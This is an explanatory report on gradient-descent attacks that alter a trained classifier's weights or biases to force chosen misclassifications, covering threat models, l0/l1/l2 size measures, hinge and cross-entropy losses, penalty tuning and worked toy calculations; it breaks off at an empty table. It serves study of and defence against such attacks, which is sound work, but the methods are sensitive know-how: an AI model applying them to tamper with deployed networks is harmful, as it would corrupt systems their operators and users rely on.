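# Gradient-descent attacks on neural network parameters: l1 and l2 penalties, the number of changed parameters, and accuracy loss

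## What is a parameter attack, and how is its size measured?

A parameter attack is a deliberate change to the stored weights or biases of a trained neural network. The network's output depends on these parameters. Weights multiply the numbers passing through the network, and biases shift them. Training sets their values, and the computer reads them from a file or memory each time it runs the network. Usually the attacker wants one input, or a few, to receive a chosen wrong label, such as a handwritten 3 labeled as an 8, while the network continues to work normally on other inputs.

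Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) started this line of work with two methods in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. Their single bias attack raises the output-layer bias of the class the attacker wants. Their gradient descent attack (GDA) searches for a change across many parameters, then keeps only part of it to limit the harm to other inputs, as Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) explain in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*. *DeepLaser* (2018), which disturbed a network's computations on a physical chip, cited only one earlier fault attack on neural networks, a software simulation. Names for the subject still vary. Liu and colleagues wrote of fault injection, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) used "weight attack" in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, and *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured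 Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses the broader term "parameter attack", as this report does.

### From activations to a label

Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The earlier layers turn an image into a vector of numbers z, the activations entering the last layer. The last layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit:

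$$\text{logits} = Wz + b$$

The matrix W has one row of weights for each class, and b has one bias for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The layer can be small. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's last layer has 2,010 parameters, or 201 for each of the ten digits (200 weights and one bias).

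How close an input is to a different label depends on its margin. Write $Z_j$ for the logit of class j and s for the source class, the one the input receives before the attack. Then

$$\text{margin} = Z_s - \max_{j \neq s} Z_j$$

and the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. It flips to whichever rival is highest, so an attacker with a particular target class in mind needs that class to be the one that overtakes.

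For example, an input to a three-class model might produce the activations z = (2, 1, 0, 1) and logits of 3.0 for the source class, 2.4 for the target class and 1.0 for the remaining class. The margin is then 0.6. Adding (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) to the target class's row of weights raises the target logit by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.0, to 3.4. The margin drops to −0.4, and the model assigns the input the target label.

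But the edited row also affects other inputs. For an input with activations (0, 1, 2, 1), the same edit lowers the target logit by 1.0, which could cause the model to misclassify an input that belongs to the target class. For an input whose first and third activations are equal, the edit leaves the logit unchanged. Changing a bias, by contrast, shifts its class's logit by the same amount for every input.

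### Loss and gradient

With one input and one row of weights, an attacker could work out the change by hand. With several inputs, or with layers further back, attackers usually use gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. It reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones and small when they are close. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for one input is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the wanted class. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

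In the last layer, the derivative of a class's logit with respect to one of its weights is the activation that the weight multiplies, and the derivative with respect to its bias is 1.

Training runs this procedure with correct labels over a large dataset. A parameter attack runs it on a finished network, with the target class as the wanted label for a handful of inputs. Zhao and colleagues compute their loss from the logits instead of the probabilities. For an attacked input with target class t it is

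$$\max\left(\max_{j \neq t} Z_j - Z_t,\ 0\right)$$

which measures how far the target class trails the leader and reaches zero once it has caught up. Their reason is practical: in a well-trained network one class takes nearly all the probability, which makes the probabilities less useful during the search.

### Altering inputs, training data or parameters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. Its closest category to a parameter attack is model poisoning, which covers attempts to modify a trained model directly. The fit is loose because NIST places model poisoning in the training stage, and most of its examples come from federated learning, where many clients jointly train one model and a malicious client can send bad updates. The taxonomy also covers evasion attacks,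 in which the attacker modifies an input to a deployed model so that the model misclassifies it, and data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples.

Evasion and parameter attacks are mathematically similar. *SNIFF* (2020) likens GDA to the fast gradient sign method, an evasion attack that slightly changes an input along the gradient of the loss. GDA also follows a gradient, but it changes the parameters instead of the input.

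An altered image affects only the network's answer to that image. Poisoned data can affect many answers, but only if the attacker reaches the training run in time. Of the three approaches, only altering stored parameters changes how a finished network treats every later input without changing the inputs. Zhao and colleagues call this the "global effect" and consider it a difficulty for the attacker, because a change made for one image can make the network mislabel thousands of others. The attack is also hard to see from outside because, as Bai and colleagues point out, neither the service provider nor the user has an odd-looking input or a tampered training run to notice.

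In *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) tried both poisoning the training data and editing a model's parameters directly. To poison a model, they gave between one and five samples a wrong label in the training data, trained the model, and checked whether it misclassified all of them. They repeated this 100 times for each number of samples. It never worked on MNIST with a convolutional network (the standard design for images). The highest success rate in any setting was 5%, for one spam email and a simple linear model. They then edited a trained convolutional network by gradient descent until its classification of a chosen digit changed. With one randomly chosen digit, accuracy on the test set fell by an average of 0.35 percentage points.

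The comparison makes direct editing look somewhat better than it should, because flipping a few labels is about the crudest form of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list several optimised poisoning methods that do hit chosen targets. Liao and colleagues still showed that an attacker who can already write to the model has little reason to tamper with the training data.

### What the attacker knows and can do

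Security researchers call a set of assumptions about the attacker a threat model. For parameter attacks, they usually assume a powerful attacker. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, all its parameters and their location in memory, and can set any parameter to any value that the number format allows. They do not assume access to the training or test data. Bai and colleagues assume the same knowledge of the model and also give the attacker a small set of ordinary samples, 128 images for one dataset and 512 for another, to check that other predictions do not change. Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker is an insider or intruder at a cloud service that trains and hosts the model. This attacker also has the training data, but not the test data that the customer holds back.

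Papers in this field call such attacks "white-box". Under NIST's stricter definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, so an attacker with the weights but no data counts as "gray-box". Researchers assume this much knowledge and access to test a system under near-worst-case conditions. A real attacker may have less, and so may not be able to achieve the same results.

An attacker can change a network's weights by provoking memory faults that alter the stored values. *BARE-AI* (2026) treats such changes as a threat whether an attacker provokes them or the hardware fails by itself. Someone who controls the server, as in the scenario of Liao and colleagues, can overwrite the parameters directly.

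Recent work drops some of these assumptions. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), the attacker can still write to the parameters but has no data and cannot run the model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) assumes that the attacker does not know the weights. An attacker without data or weights cannot compute the gradients described above, so gradient-descent attacks still need the older, stronger assumptions.

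Because of the global effect, many attackers work with two groups of inputs. They try to change the labels of the attacked inputs while preserving the labels of the kept inputs, which stand in for all the inputs they cannot check. Bai and colleagues use their 128 or 512 samples as kept inputs. GDA has no kept inputs, so it has to rely on keeping the parameter change small.

### Three ways to measure a change

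The change, or delta, is the vector of differences between the attacked parameters and the original ones. In the toy case it was (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). There are three standard ways to measure its size.

- The l0 count is the number of parameters whose value changed. Here it is 2.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes: 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0), or about 0.71. For a weight matrix it also goes by the name of Frobenius norm.

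The count ignores how far each parameter moved, while the l2 norm says almost nothing about how many did. Consider a layer of 2,000 weights and two ways to alter it:

| Change | l0 count | l1 norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to a single weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1/√2000 (about 0.0224) to every weight | 2,000 | 44.7 | 1 |

The two changes have the same l2 norm, but the spread-out one alters 2,000 times as many parameters and has an l1 norm about 45 times as large.

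In real attacks too, the attack that is smaller by l0 count can be larger by l2 norm, though the difference is less dramatic. Zhao and colleagues built two versions of their fault sneaking attack (FSA), one minimising the l0 count and one minimising the l2 norm, and ran both on the 2,010 parameters of their MNIST network's last layer. With one attacked image and nine kept ones, the count-minimising version changed 1,026 parameters, with an l2 norm of 863. The norm-minimising version changed more parameters, 1,431, but its l2 norm was less than half as large, at 393.

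Zhao and colleagues count the changed parameters because each additional one makes the attack harder to carry out in hardware. They use the l2 norm as a guide to how much the attack disturbs the network. This is plausible, but only tests on other inputs can show whether it is true. For attacks that flip individual stored bits, researchers often count the flips instead, because one parameter occupies several bits.

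The l0 count rises by one as soon as a parameter leaves its original value and then stays constant however far the parameter moves, so its gradient gives no direction for descent. The l1 and l2 norms grow with the distance moved, so an attacker who uses gradient descent penalises one of them, even when the aim is to change few parameters.

### Success and damage

The three norms measure the size of an attack, but not whether it worked or what else it broke. The attack success rate measures whether it worked, as the share of attacked inputs, or of attack attempts, that end in the target class. To measure the damage, papers report clean accuracy, which is the attacked network's accuracy on ordinary test inputs that the attack did not target.

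Papers compute success rate and clean accuracy in slightly different ways. Zhao and colleagues attack several images with a single parameter change and report the share of those images that are classified as their targets. Bai and colleagues run 1,000 separate attacks on one image each and report the share of attacks that succeed. Zhao and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the full test set, whereas Bai and colleagues leave out the attacked image and the samples the attacker used.

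Clean accuracy after an attack also means little without the accuracy before it. Bai and colleagues' own method lowered one network's accuracy from 92.16% to 88.20% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another's from 69.50% to 69.41% on ImageNet, a much harder collection. The CIFAR-10 network lost about four points and the ImageNet network lost 0.09, although the CIFAR-10 network still had the higher accuracy after the attack. The success rate was 100% in both cases.

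No single number is enough to measure a parameter attack. Suppose an attacker raises the target class's bias by 1,000. The l0 count is 1, the lowest possible, and the success rate is 100%, because every input is now classified as the target class. But on a test set with ten equally common classes, clean accuracy is only 10%.

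## How does gradient descent steer a network to a chosen class?

To avoid ruining the network for other inputs, an attacker looks for a change that is only just large enough, usually by minimising a sum of two terms. Write θ for the original parameters, δ for the change, x for the attacked input and t for the target class. The sum is then

$$\text{loss}(\theta+\delta,\ x,\ t) + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

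The norm is l1 or l2, and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily a large change is penalized relative to missing the target. With several attacked inputs, the attacker adds up their losses. The sum can also include losses for inputs whose classification should stay the same, with their original labels as targets.

Papers define this objective differently, so a large λ does not always mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues weight each input's loss separately and leave the size of the change unweighted, so a large weight in their formula acts like a small λ here. Bai and colleagues use λ to weight the loss on the kept inputs, and they cap the number of bit flips instead of penalising a norm.

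### One iteration

The search starts from δ = 0 and repeats a short cycle. In the earlier toy classifier, the activations are z = (2, 1, 0, 1) and the logits are 3.0 for the source class, 2.4 for the target class and 1.0 for the remaining class. In this example, the attacker changes only the last layer's weights, and uses cross-entropy, a penalty of λ times the squared l2 norm with λ = 1, and a step size of 0.05.

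1. Forward pass: the network computes the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.594, 0.326 and 0.080.
2. Loss: the cross-entropy towards the target class is −ln 0.326, or 1.12.
3. Gradient: the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the target. This gives 0.594, −0.674 and 0.080. Multiplying each number by the activations gives the gradient for that class's row of weights. For the target row it is −0.674 × (2, 1, 0, 1).
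4. Penalty: the gradient of the squared l2 penalty is 2λδ, which is zero in the first iteration because nothing has changed yet.
5. Step: the attacker subtracts 0.05 times the total gradient. The target row gains (0.067, 0.034, 0, 0.034), and the source row loses (0.059, 0.030, 0, 0.030).
6. Check: the source logit is now 2.82 and the target logit 2.60. The margin has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.22, but the label is still the old one, so the cycle repeats.

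In the second iteration, the penalty removes a tenth of the change made so far, and the loss gradient adds a new step. The target logit reaches 2.76 and the source logit falls to 2.69, so the network now outputs the target label. Without the penalty, the target logit would lead by 0.11 instead of 0.07.

For layers further back, the attacker needs backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a deep network. Write $e^l$ for the derivatives of the loss with respect to the summed inputs $u^l$ of the neurons in layer l. Each layer's values follow from those of the layer after it:

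$$e^{l} = \left((W^{l+1})^{\top} e^{l+1}\right) \odot \sigma'(u^{l})$$

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function, the non-linear function each neuron applies to its summed input, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The derivative with respect to a weight is the activation entering it times the e of the neuron it feeds, and the derivative with respect to a bias is that neuron's e. One backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter, so the same equations work for attacking an early layer.

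### Cross-entropy or a hinge on the logits

Zhao and colleagues use a hinge loss, which they took from the Carlini–Wagner evasion attack. It equals the highest rival logit minus the target logit, with a floor at zero. Its gradient is −z for the target row, z for the leading rival's row, and zero for all other rows.

In the toy case, one step of 0.05 along this gradient raises the target logit by 0.3 and lowers the source logit by 0.3, so both become 2.7. The loss is now zero, so the descent stops with the two classes tied. To put the target clearly ahead, attackers add a safety margin. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the Carlini–Wagner loss with a floor of −κ instead of zero, so the loss keeps falling until the target logit leads by κ.

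Bai and colleagues use two hinges. They take the highest logit outside the source class before the attack as a reference. The target logit must end above this reference by a set slack, and the source logit must end below it by the same slack. With a slack of 0.2, the toy network's target logit would have to reach 2.6 and its source logit fall to 2.2. They set the slack to 10 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they started at 3 and went up to 10 if the attack failed.

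Unlike the hinge loss, cross-entropy never stops contributing to the gradient. Its derivative for the target logit is the target's probability minus 1, which shrinks toward zero as the target pulls ahead but never reaches it. If the descent continues after the label flips, the parameter change keeps growing until the penalty balances the loss. An attacker with one input can stop at the flip, but the hinge has an advantage when there are several, because inputs that already have their wanted labels add nothing to its gradient and the next step depends only on the inputs that are still wrong.

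Zhao and colleagues used logits because one class's probability dominates the others. This dominance is a serious problem for a loss built directly on the target's probability p, because the derivative with respect to the target logit has size p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p = 0.001. Cross-entropy mostly avoids this problem because the logarithm cancels the factor p, leaving a derivative of −(1 − p), or −0.999 in the same example. Cross-entropy and the hinge therefore give almost the same gradient at the start of an attack on a very confident network.

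### Too small or too large a lambda

The toy case also shows what λ does. Suppose the attacker uses the plain hinge with the squared l2 penalty and edits only the target row. The smallest change that raises the target logit by r is r × z/6, where 6 is the squared length of z, and its squared l2 norm is r²/6. The attacker therefore minimises

$$0.6 - r + \lambda\,\frac{r^2}{6}$$

for r between 0 and 0.6. The minimum is at r = 3/λ, or at 0.6 if 3/λ is larger than that. With any λ up to 5, the target logit catches up. With λ = 10 it rises by only 0.3 and the search settles halfway, with a modified network that still gives the old label.

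When λ is below the threshold, the best parameter change under the hinge loss doesn't depend on λ, while under cross-entropy a smaller λ puts the target logit further above the others. This disturbs the network's outputs on other inputs more, and the attacker gains only a more confident wrong answer. At λ = 0, cross-entropy has no best change, because a larger change always lowers the loss slightly more.

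The threshold in this example is the squared length of z divided by twice the gap between the two logits. It differs from input to input, and an input that the network classifies confidently usually needs a smaller λ. Because λ is hard to fix in advance, attackers tend to search for it. Bai and colleagues start their λ at 100 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet and halve it whenever the attack fails. After eight failed values, they double the number of bit flips allowed and start again. Their λ protects the kept inputs instead of limiting a norm, but an attacker can search for a norm penalty's λ in the same way, starting with the setting that should do the least harm and relaxing it until the attack works.

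### The single bias attack

The simpler of the two methods that Liu and colleagues published in 2017 does not need gradient descent. According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), they had noticed that some parameters control the network's outputs linearly. The clearest example is an output-layer bias. Adding c to the target class's bias makes the network choose that class once c exceeds the gap between the target's output and the highest output. In the toy case, any c above 0.6 is enough.

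Raising the target class's bias by c also flips every other input whose target logit trails the leader by less than c to the target class. An attacker can be more selective by editing weights instead. Adding c × z/6 to the target row raises the attacked input's target logit by c, but the rise for another input depends on how similar its activations are to z. For an input with activations (0, 1, 2, 1), the rise is a third of c. If the attacker needs a rise of 0.6, the weight edit raises this other input's target logit by 0.2, and the bias edit raises it by 0.6.

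Liu and colleagues also attacked biases in hidden layers, the layers before the output. According to Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, this works only in networks with the ReLU activation function, and the bias has to change by a large amount. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron's output can grow without limit as its bias rises, whereas a sigmoid neuron's output never exceeds 1.

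If one neuron in the last hidden layer has a large enough output, the network predicts the class with the largest weight on that neuron, regardless of the other neurons' outputs. The attacker therefore cannot reach every target class through every neuron. This fits the remark by Zhao and colleagues that the 2017 method profiles a "sink class".

Changing one output bias can be enough to misclassify many inputs if they all share a target class. If the targets differ, the inputs may need contradictory changes to the biases. Suppose the attacker wants one image of a 3 labeled as an 8, and one image of an 8 labeled as a 3. The first image needs the bias for 8 to rise relative to the bias for 3, and the second needs the opposite. Because both images start with the correct label, no change to the biases alone can produce both errors. Conflicts can also be less direct. If one image needs a large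 increase in the bias for its target class, that class may then outscore the target class of another image.

Zhao and colleagues tested changing only biases in the last layer of their MNIST network, with no kept inputs. This worked every time for one image, with two changed biases, and for two images, with four, but it never worked for four or eight images. They presumably counted an attempt as failed unless every image reached its target, since raising a single bias is always enough to flip at least one image. One bias would therefore have been enough for the single image, so their search did not find the smallest possible number of changes.

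Changing only weights worked every time, even for eight images, though it took changing hundreds of them. This works because weights multiply activations, which differ from image to image. In principle, an attacker can use each class's 200 weights to set the logits of up to 200 images independently, as long as no image's activations are a weighted sum of the others'.

### The gradient descent attack

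Dumont and colleagues explain that GDA uses gradients to estimate how much changing each parameter would alter the output probability of a given label. Wang and colleagues describe the search as "layerwise", which presumably means it adjusts one layer's parameters while the rest stay fixed.

If GDA follows the probability itself, as Dumont and colleagues' description suggests, its gradients are tiny when the network is confident. The attack can still work, because the gradient's direction is still useful and the attacker can make up for its small size with a larger step.

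It is unclear from later accounts which norm GDA penalises, if any. Zhao and colleagues say only that it cannot handle the l0 count, which is consistent with an l1 penalty, an l2 penalty or none. Accounts also differ on how many inputs it can attack at once. Zhao and colleagues write that the 2017 method can cause only one misclassification, and Khalid and colleagues describe GDA as targeting one specified input. Bai and colleagues group it with methods designed for several inputs, but they test it on one image at a time.

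Tests by Bai and colleagues are good evidence that the search used by the gradient descent attack (GDA) works. They adapted GDA to quantized networks, which store each weight as a small whole number of steps, and attacked 1,000 images on each of eight networks. GDA succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on every network. It was also faster than their own method, taking 0.67 seconds per image instead of 113 on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, and 62 seconds instead of 223 on ImageNet. This is partly because GDA doesn't process additional inputs whose classifications should stay the same.

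### A penalised attack from 2018

Liao and colleagues published a penalised objective in March 2018, more than a year before the fault sneaking attack. Their loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked inputs plus α times the squared l2 distance between the new and old weights, so α has the same role as λ. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) nonetheless credits Zhao and colleagues with formally stating the search for where to inject faults as an optimization problem.

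In the convolutional network, the attack changes only the output layer and the fully connected layer before it, in which every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. Each layer it changes has its own coefficient α. The attack is limited to these two layers because it is hard to choose a good coefficient for every layer.

The attack checks the labels after every step and stops once all the attacked inputs have their target labels. If some still don't after 10,000 iterations, it multiplies α by 0.9 and continues. This relaxes the penalty slowly, since halving α takes seven cuts, or 70,000 iterations. For the convolutional network, the step size was 0.000001, a thousandth of the one used in training.

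Taking small steps and stopping as soon as the last input flips also limits the change to the parameters. Liao and colleagues report no runs without the penalty, so their results do not show how much the penalty itself limits the change.

Their procedure also runs until it succeeds, with no limit on the number of iterations, so a difficult set of inputs reduces accuracy instead of producing a failed attack. They attacked a spam filter built on logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per word, to make it accept chosen spam emails. With one email, the filter's accuracy fell by an average of 0.68 percentage points. With five, it fell by nearly 45 points. Spam and legitimate mail each make up about half of that dataset, so the filter was then not much better than random guessing.

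The convolutional network lost much less accuracy on MNIST, only 0.39 points with two attacked digits. Liao and colleagues suggest that linear models are more sensitive to changes in their parameters, and that convolutional networks tend to overfit, which makes it easier to fit a few exceptions. They did not test either explanation.

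## What do the l1 and l2 penalties do to the change?

The smallest change that gives the target label depends on which norm the attacker penalises. An l2 penalty favours many small changes, while an l1 penalty favours a few large ones. In the last layer, an attacker can calculate the smallest change exactly for either norm.

### The smallest change to the last layer

Suppose the target class is the runner-up and its logit is m below the source logit. The attacker adds a vector a to the target row of the weight matrix and a vector b to the source row. For an input with activations z, the target logit changes by a · z and the source logit by b · z, so the two logits tie when

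$$(a-b)\cdot z = m$$

Many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation. To find the pair with the smallest l2 norm, treat the left side as the dot product of the whole change (a, b) with the vector (z, −z), whose length is √2‖z‖. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the change needs an l2 norm of at least m/(√2‖z‖). It reaches that minimum only when it points in the same direction as (z, −z):

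$$a = \frac{m}{2}\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^2},\qquad b=-a,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

Under the l1 norm, the attacker wants to close as much of the gap as possible with each unit of change. A unit of change to a weight moves the logit by the activation that the weight multiplies, so the best weight is the one at the largest activation, $z_j$. Raising that single weight in the target row by $m/z_j$ closes the whole gap. Lowering the same weight in the source row by that amount works equally well. (If activations can be negative, the largest absolute value counts.)

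For example, take z = (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0), which has length 4, and a margin of m = 4.

| Smallest change under | Added to the target row | Added to the source row | l0 count | l1 norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.375, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0) | the same numbers, negative | 10 | 2 | 0.707 |
| l1 | (1.333, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | nothing | 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The l2 solution raises the target logit by 2 and lowers the source logit by 2. The l1 solution raises the target logit by 4. Either change makes the two logits equal, and any further change in the same direction flips the label.

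Editing both rows reduces the l2 norm needed for the change, but not the l1 norm. An attacker who edits only the target row, as in the earlier toy example, needs an l2 norm of m/‖z‖, which is 1 here instead of 0.707.

A bias behaves like a weight with an activation of 1. If the attacker can also change the two biases, the l2 answer changes them too, for a total of 12 parameters, and its norm falls slightly to 0.686. The l1 answer changes a bias only if every activation is below 1. In that case, changing a bias has the largest effect per unit of change, and the single bias attack of Liu and colleagues gives the smallest possible l1 change to the last layer.

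The l2 formula has to be adjusted if a third class's logit is too far above the target's. Suppose the source logit is 10, the target logit is 6 and a third class has 9. The even split brings the source and the target to 8, so the model predicts the third class. The smallest l2 change that works brings all three logits to 8.33. It changes 15 weights and has a norm of 0.736. The l1 solution still changes only one weight, which has to be in the target row because lowering the source logit would make the model predict the third class.

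Engineers who repair networks also want a small change that gives a chosen input a different label. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy network with logits of 11 and −11 and activations of 10 and 1 entering the output layer. For the second class to lead by 0.1, the difference between the logits must change by 22.1. The smallest l1 change to the output layer that achieves this is 22.1/10 = 2.21, and it changes only one weight, moving the first class's weight on the activation of 10 from 1 to −1.21.

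### Why the two norms give such different answers

*Basis Pursuit and LASSO*, a teaching page from TU Berlin, illustrates the difference with two unknowns and one linear equation. The solutions of the equation form a line, and the smallest solution is the point where a growing ball around the origin first touches it. The l2 ball is a circle, which usually touches the line at a point where both unknowns are non-zero. The l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and it usually touches the line at a corner, where one unknown is zero.

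With more unknowns, the line becomes a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general formula for the distance from a point x to the hyperplane w · x + b = 0 under any lp norm:

$$\text{distance}_p = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

In a parameter attack, the point is the list of original weights, the hyperplane contains all the weights that produce a tie, and w is the vector (z, −z). For p = 2, q is also 2, so the margin is divided by the length of w. For p = 1, q is infinite, so the margin is divided by the largest activation. The l∞ norm, at the opposite extreme from l1, measures only the largest single change. For this norm, the margin is divided by the sum of all the activations over both rows, which is 16 in the example, so the smallest l∞ change moves each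 of the ten useful weights by 4/16 = 0.25.

The same geometry applies to evasion attacks. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard use the l2 formula to find the smallest change to an image. If the classifier is linear, the change needed to reach class k has length

$$\frac{Z_s-Z_k}{\lVert w_k-w_s\rVert_2}$$

where $w_k$ and $w_s$ are the two classes' rows of weights. The denominator differs from class to class, so the easiest class to reach isn't always the runner-up. With a change to the last layer's weights, the denominator is √2‖z‖ for every class, so the runner-up is always the cheapest target.

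For a deep network, DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current image, takes the step given by the formula, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to get past the tie. In the worked example, the same factor would put the target logit ahead by 0.08. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but it found smaller changes than an earlier penalised search. On one MNIST network, its average change was 20% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 25% for the penalised search, and it took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with more than four seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average changes were almost equal, at 2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for the penalised search.

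### How lambda acts under each norm

With the hinge loss and a squared l2 penalty, the search closes only part of the gap if λ is too high, as in the earlier toy case, because closing each further unit of the gap adds more to the penalty than closing the one before. In the worked example, the search closes the whole gap for any λ up to 4 and half of it at λ = 8.

Under an l1 penalty, closing each unit of the gap adds λ/3 to the penalty and lowers the loss by 1. If λ is below 3, it is best to close the whole gap. If λ is above 3, it is best to change nothing. The unsquared l2 norm has the same all-or-nothing behaviour, with a threshold of about 5.66. An attacker who uses the squared norm can therefore see from a partly closed gap that λ is somewhat too high, but can't see this from the minimum with the other two penalties.

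### An exact formula for any one layer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extended the l2 formula to earlier layers. Their Theorem 3.1 starts from the logits that the attacker wants, and gives the smallest change to the weight matrix of layer N that produces exactly those logits:

$$\Delta W_N^{*}=\left(h^{-1}(\tilde Y)-h^{-1}(Y)\right)R^{\dagger}$$

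Y holds the original logits and Ỹ the desired ones, with one column per input. The function h is the rest of the network, which maps the summed inputs of layer N's neurons to the logits, so the bracket is the required change in those summed inputs. R holds the activations entering layer N, and R† is its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

For a single input with activations z entering the layer, the smallest change that moves the summed inputs by a vector Δu has an l2 norm of ‖Δu‖/‖z‖. In the last layer, the summed inputs are the logits. Moving the target logit up by m/2 and the source logit down by m/2 gives ‖Δu‖ = m/√2, so the norm is m/(√2‖z‖), as before.

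The proof uses the fact that any two changes with the same effect on the chosen inputs differ by a matrix Q that has no effect on those inputs. Evans and Tanner show that Q is perpendicular to the change given by the formula, so adding Q to that change can only increase the l2 norm.

The theorem also covers kept inputs, by requiring that their logits don't change. In the worked example, suppose the attacker wants to preserve the logits of an input with activations (0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2). The change can then use only (3, 1, 0, 1, 0, −1), the part of z perpendicular to those activations. This part has length √12, or about 3.46, while z has length 4, so the smallest l2 norm rises from 0.707 to 0.816. The more the kept input's activations resemble z, the shorter the usable part is and the larger the change has to be. If the attacked input's activations are a weighted sum of the kept inputs' activations,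 no exact solution exists. An attacker usually needs to preserve only the kept inputs' labels, not their exact logits, so the smallest norm needed for an attack can be lower.

Many different sets of logits would also give the attacked input the target label. In the last layer, the even split between source and target needs the smallest change, but in an earlier layer another set might need a smaller one. So for earlier layers, the formula with an even split gives a change that is certain to flip the label, but not necessarily the smallest one that does.

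### What goes wrong in hidden layers

The formula contains an inverse of h, so the later layers must be locally invertible. This means the attacker must be able to work backwards from the wanted logits to values in layer N, at least close to the original values. ReLU breaks this condition wherever it outputs zero, because every negative input gives the same result. Evans and Tanner's test used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. For ReLU and for pooling, which summarises several values as one, they suggest choosing any set of earlier values that produces the required output. The formula then gives an upper bound on the smallest change. Convolutions, skip connections and batch normalisation fit the theorem as long as the later layers remain invertible.

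A small network from *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with ReLU. For the input (3, 4), its two hidden neurons receive −5 and 2. ReLU turns these into 0 and 2, and the logits are −2 and 2. Closing this gap of 4 in the output layer takes an l1 change of 4/2 = 2. In the hidden layer, lowering one weight by 0.5 brings the second neuron to 0, which makes both logits 0. Lowering that weight further has no effect, because ReLU keeps the neuron at 0. To put the other class ahead, the attacker also has to lift the first neuron above 0, which takes a further change of just over 1.25. The total change in the hidden layer is therefore just over 1.75, still slightly less than the output layer needs but far more than the 0.5 that produced the tie.

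*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) explains why the smallest change to a single hidden layer is hard to find. A weight before a ReLU affects both how large a neuron's output is and whether the neuron is active at all. This makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The output layer is much easier, because finding its smallest l1 or l∞ change is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software can solve it for many inputs at once.

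Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty by giving the network two sets of weights, one to decide which neurons are active and one to compute their outputs. They then edit only the second set. An engineer can do this, but an attacker who can only overwrite the stored weights of an ordinary network can't. *WARP* (2026) repairs Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It treats the effect of a weight change as linear and solves for the smallest l2-type change that corrects the predictions for some inputs and preserves those for others. An attacker could set up the same problem with wrong labels in place of the corrected ones.

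The worst case is harder still if every parameter can change within a given range. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks, checking whether all the allowed settings are safe is ∀ℝ-complete, meaning as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. These results concern the hardest possible networks. They rule out a fast method that always finds the exact minimum, but gradient descent can still find a small change in an ordinary network.

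### A test with three values of lambda

Evans and Tanner compared their formula with a penalised search on a five-layer LeakyReLU network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one input, they calculated the smallest change for each layer, using the even split plus a shift of 0.001 to get past the tie. Then they trained one layer at a time for 3,000 epochs to minimise the cross-entropy towards the runner-up class plus λ times the squared l2 norm of the change. The table shows the norm of each change and whether the label flipped.

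| Layer | Calculated minimum | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
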